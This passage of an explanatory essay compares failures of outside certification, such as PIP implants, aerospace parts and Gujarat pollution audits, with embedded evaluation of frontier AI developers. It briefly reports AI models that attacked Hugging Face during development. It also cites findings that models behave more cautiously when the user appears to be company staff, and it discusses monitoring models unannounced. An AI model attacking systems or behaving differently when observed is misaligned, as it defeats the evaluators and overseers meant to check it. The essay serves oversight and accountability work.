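An honest outside certifier can also check the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It needed an outside certifier to sell them in the European Union, so it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed PIP's quality system on visits it announced beforehand. PIP was filling many of the implants with a cheaper silicone gel that nobody had approved for medical use, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff hid the evidence before the visits. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures.

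TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. Laboratory tests of a few implants taken from the shelf could have revealed the deception, which years of quality-system reviews had missed. European rules now require surprise audits of makers of such devices at least once every five years.

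### Criteria and raw data

Writing the pass criterion before the test stops people from choosing one that suits the result. Some of the best evidence that this matters comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Around 2000, researchers began having to register that outcome in advance, and only two of the 25 later trials found a benefit. The trials also changed in other ways, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

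But dishonest people can falsify results to just meet a fixed criterion. Gujarat's limits were clear and public, and auditors reported readings just below them. The criterion can also be wrong, as Boeing's four-second assumption was.

Preserving raw data helps most when somebody has selected the good results. Aerospace suppliers sometimes needed to test only a sample of each batch, but had to test the whole batch if one sampled part failed. The Los Angeles Times describes how to cheat by putting the failed part back and picking another until the whole sample passes. If one part in ten is bad, a random sample of 20 has only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no bad parts, but a supplier who keeps replacing failed parts can always produce such a sample. A log of every part tested would expose the replacements.

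A log is useless if people falsify it, and even apparently honest records can be wrong. In 1989 an engine disk broke up in flight, causing an airliner crash that killed 112 people. Investigators recalled six other disks. The engine maker had recorded all six as coming from the same batch of titanium as the broken one, but chemical analysis showed that this could not be true. Organisations should therefore keep the specimen as well as the paperwork. An AI developer should keep the exact version of the model it tested, so that someone else can repeat the test.

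### Safety staff and the power to stop

Quality staff who answer to the project manager, as Perkin-Elmer's did until 1982, have a reason to keep quiet about delays. But there is little evidence that moving them elsewhere solves the problem. After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. The accident investigation board found that safety staff supporting the programme still depended on it for most of their funding, which weakened their independence. A separate reporting line does little if the project controls the budget or if the staff lack expertise, as most of the inspectors on Hubble did.

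Somebody must also have the power to stop a release, because otherwise the organisation can ignore an accurate warning. The penalties in Gujarat are evidence for this. But organisations often don't use this power. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, and the British certifier could have suspended Arconic's certificate when the company ignored its questions. Both waited for better information. A rule that stops a release when information is missing would probably help more than giving more discretion to people who already hesitate to use it.

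### Employees who report and people who sign

Employees often know about a bad result long before an auditor does. The aerospace supplier Voi-Shan used the approval stamp of a nonexistent "Inspector 11" to pass defective parts. Two of the company's inspectors made the allegations that led to a criminal investigation. A lawyer for one of them estimated that the stamp had appeared on 37,000 certifications.

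*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the large frauds it studied in American health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In health care, someone who reports fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Industries differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward.

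Some reports will be wrong, so somebody competent has to judge them. Michael Meadows, an inspector in California, refused to certify a missile casing that he thought was cracked. He said his boss asked whether he would feel the same in an unemployment line, and the company fired him. The company's general manager replied that its metallurgist had sided against Meadows, and that it had already destroyed another casing to settle an earlier objection. He and Meadows disagreed even about what that test had proved. An outside metallurgist might have settled whether the casing was cracked, which protecting Meadows's job would not have done.

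Personal liability makes people think harder before they sign. Whoever used the Inspector 11 stamp apparently preferred not to use a real person's stamp. A reliable record of who approved what would also have helped in the Goodrich case, where the account of the false brake report rests mainly on one employee's word. But liability does little to prevent honest mistakes, and punishment can come very late, as with the Genoa bridge, where the first verdicts came almost eight years after the collapse. A junior employee who signed what a manager wanted can also be held liable.

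Small consequences that come quickly may work better. When auditors in Gujarat began to earn more for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers had not randomised that change, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the whole package. The incentive also worked only because engineers could soon find out which auditors had been accurate.

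### Audits of AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends that leading developers reach this level soon. Level 4 audits could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

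The proposal recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The public might see only a redacted report, but the company's board and executives would get the full one, as would regulators in some cases. The proposal does not settle who should pay the auditors, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

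Auditors in Gujarat already needed certificates and could lose them, yet nearly three in ten of their readings were false. This is reason to doubt that accreditation alone will do much, and the same doubt applies to new legislation. Illinois passed an AI audit law in July 2026, and California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public registry of AI auditors. A mandatory audit achieves little if the developer can pick a lenient auditor, and a registry doesn't by itself change who hires the auditors.

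#### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, much earlier than that. Evaluators who arrive at the end also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology, received four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

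The arrangements so far differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and developer | Selection and payment | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic selects and pays | Training, decisions and staff, much as an employee would | Evaluator publishes; Anthropic may redact confidential material |
| METR at Anthropic | METR uses its own funds | Employee-level access for six researchers | Evaluator publishes; Anthropic may redact confidential material |
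| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI selects | Selected models and records, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Apollo publishes, and may describe the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI selects | OpenAI's own alignment tests, and approved models, documents and researchers | Transluce reports to OpenAI and the public |

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises that evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. The access looks good, but the financial arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess,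 a standard Accenture would probably not meet (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic itself says that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it is not wholly independent of them. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them (NPR). A developer can withdraw this access as easily as it could withdraw funding.

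OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A fourth firm, Goodfire, will also publish findings, but it looks more like a contractor than an auditor because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

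According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves team members and can choose which employees they speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. An employee as worried as Roger Boisjoly was about the O-rings could not speak to them in private. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to see other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

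Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners but has still not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right.

#### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary pledge in a White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, although it selected the evaluators and negotiated the terms. American aviation law is only a little stricter about selection, since the FAA must now approve Boeing's certifying staff but Boeing still employs them.

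### Secrecy, cost and scarce experts

Developers have real secrets, but it is hard to settle who decides what counts as one. Dario Amodei's terms for Anthropic let the company remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

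METR's October assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research offers a partial solution. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusions, but they know which ones they must take on trust. METR also reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat), an awkward finding for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

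Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Smaller developers could not match that, but companies could pay into a common pool according to their size.

People with the right skills are harder to find than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also thinks a million documents are as useless as none unless auditors can talk to staff. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard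 to understand" (Mother Jones).

METR's team at Anthropic is twice as large, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate. Rotation would also help with the worry that embedded evaluators who share desks and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

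Random assignment on the Gujarat model would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, and each new team would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this learning takes a long time. An outside body could still choose the evaluator and hold the money for its fee, even with only a few candidates.

### When the tests themselves are immature

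The engineers who repeated readings in Gujarat used settled methods to measure known pollutants, but AI evaluators do not have methods that good. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply much beyond the specific test settings. But he thinks the evidence can be meaningful, and that it now shows fairly strongly that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

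Models may also behave differently for evaluators. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. An evaluator embedded in the company could easily look like an employee. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is looking, much as the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

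If two evaluators use the same unreliable test, they may agree and both be wrong. A second evaluator should therefore use a different method where one exists, as Kodak did with Hubble's spare mirror.
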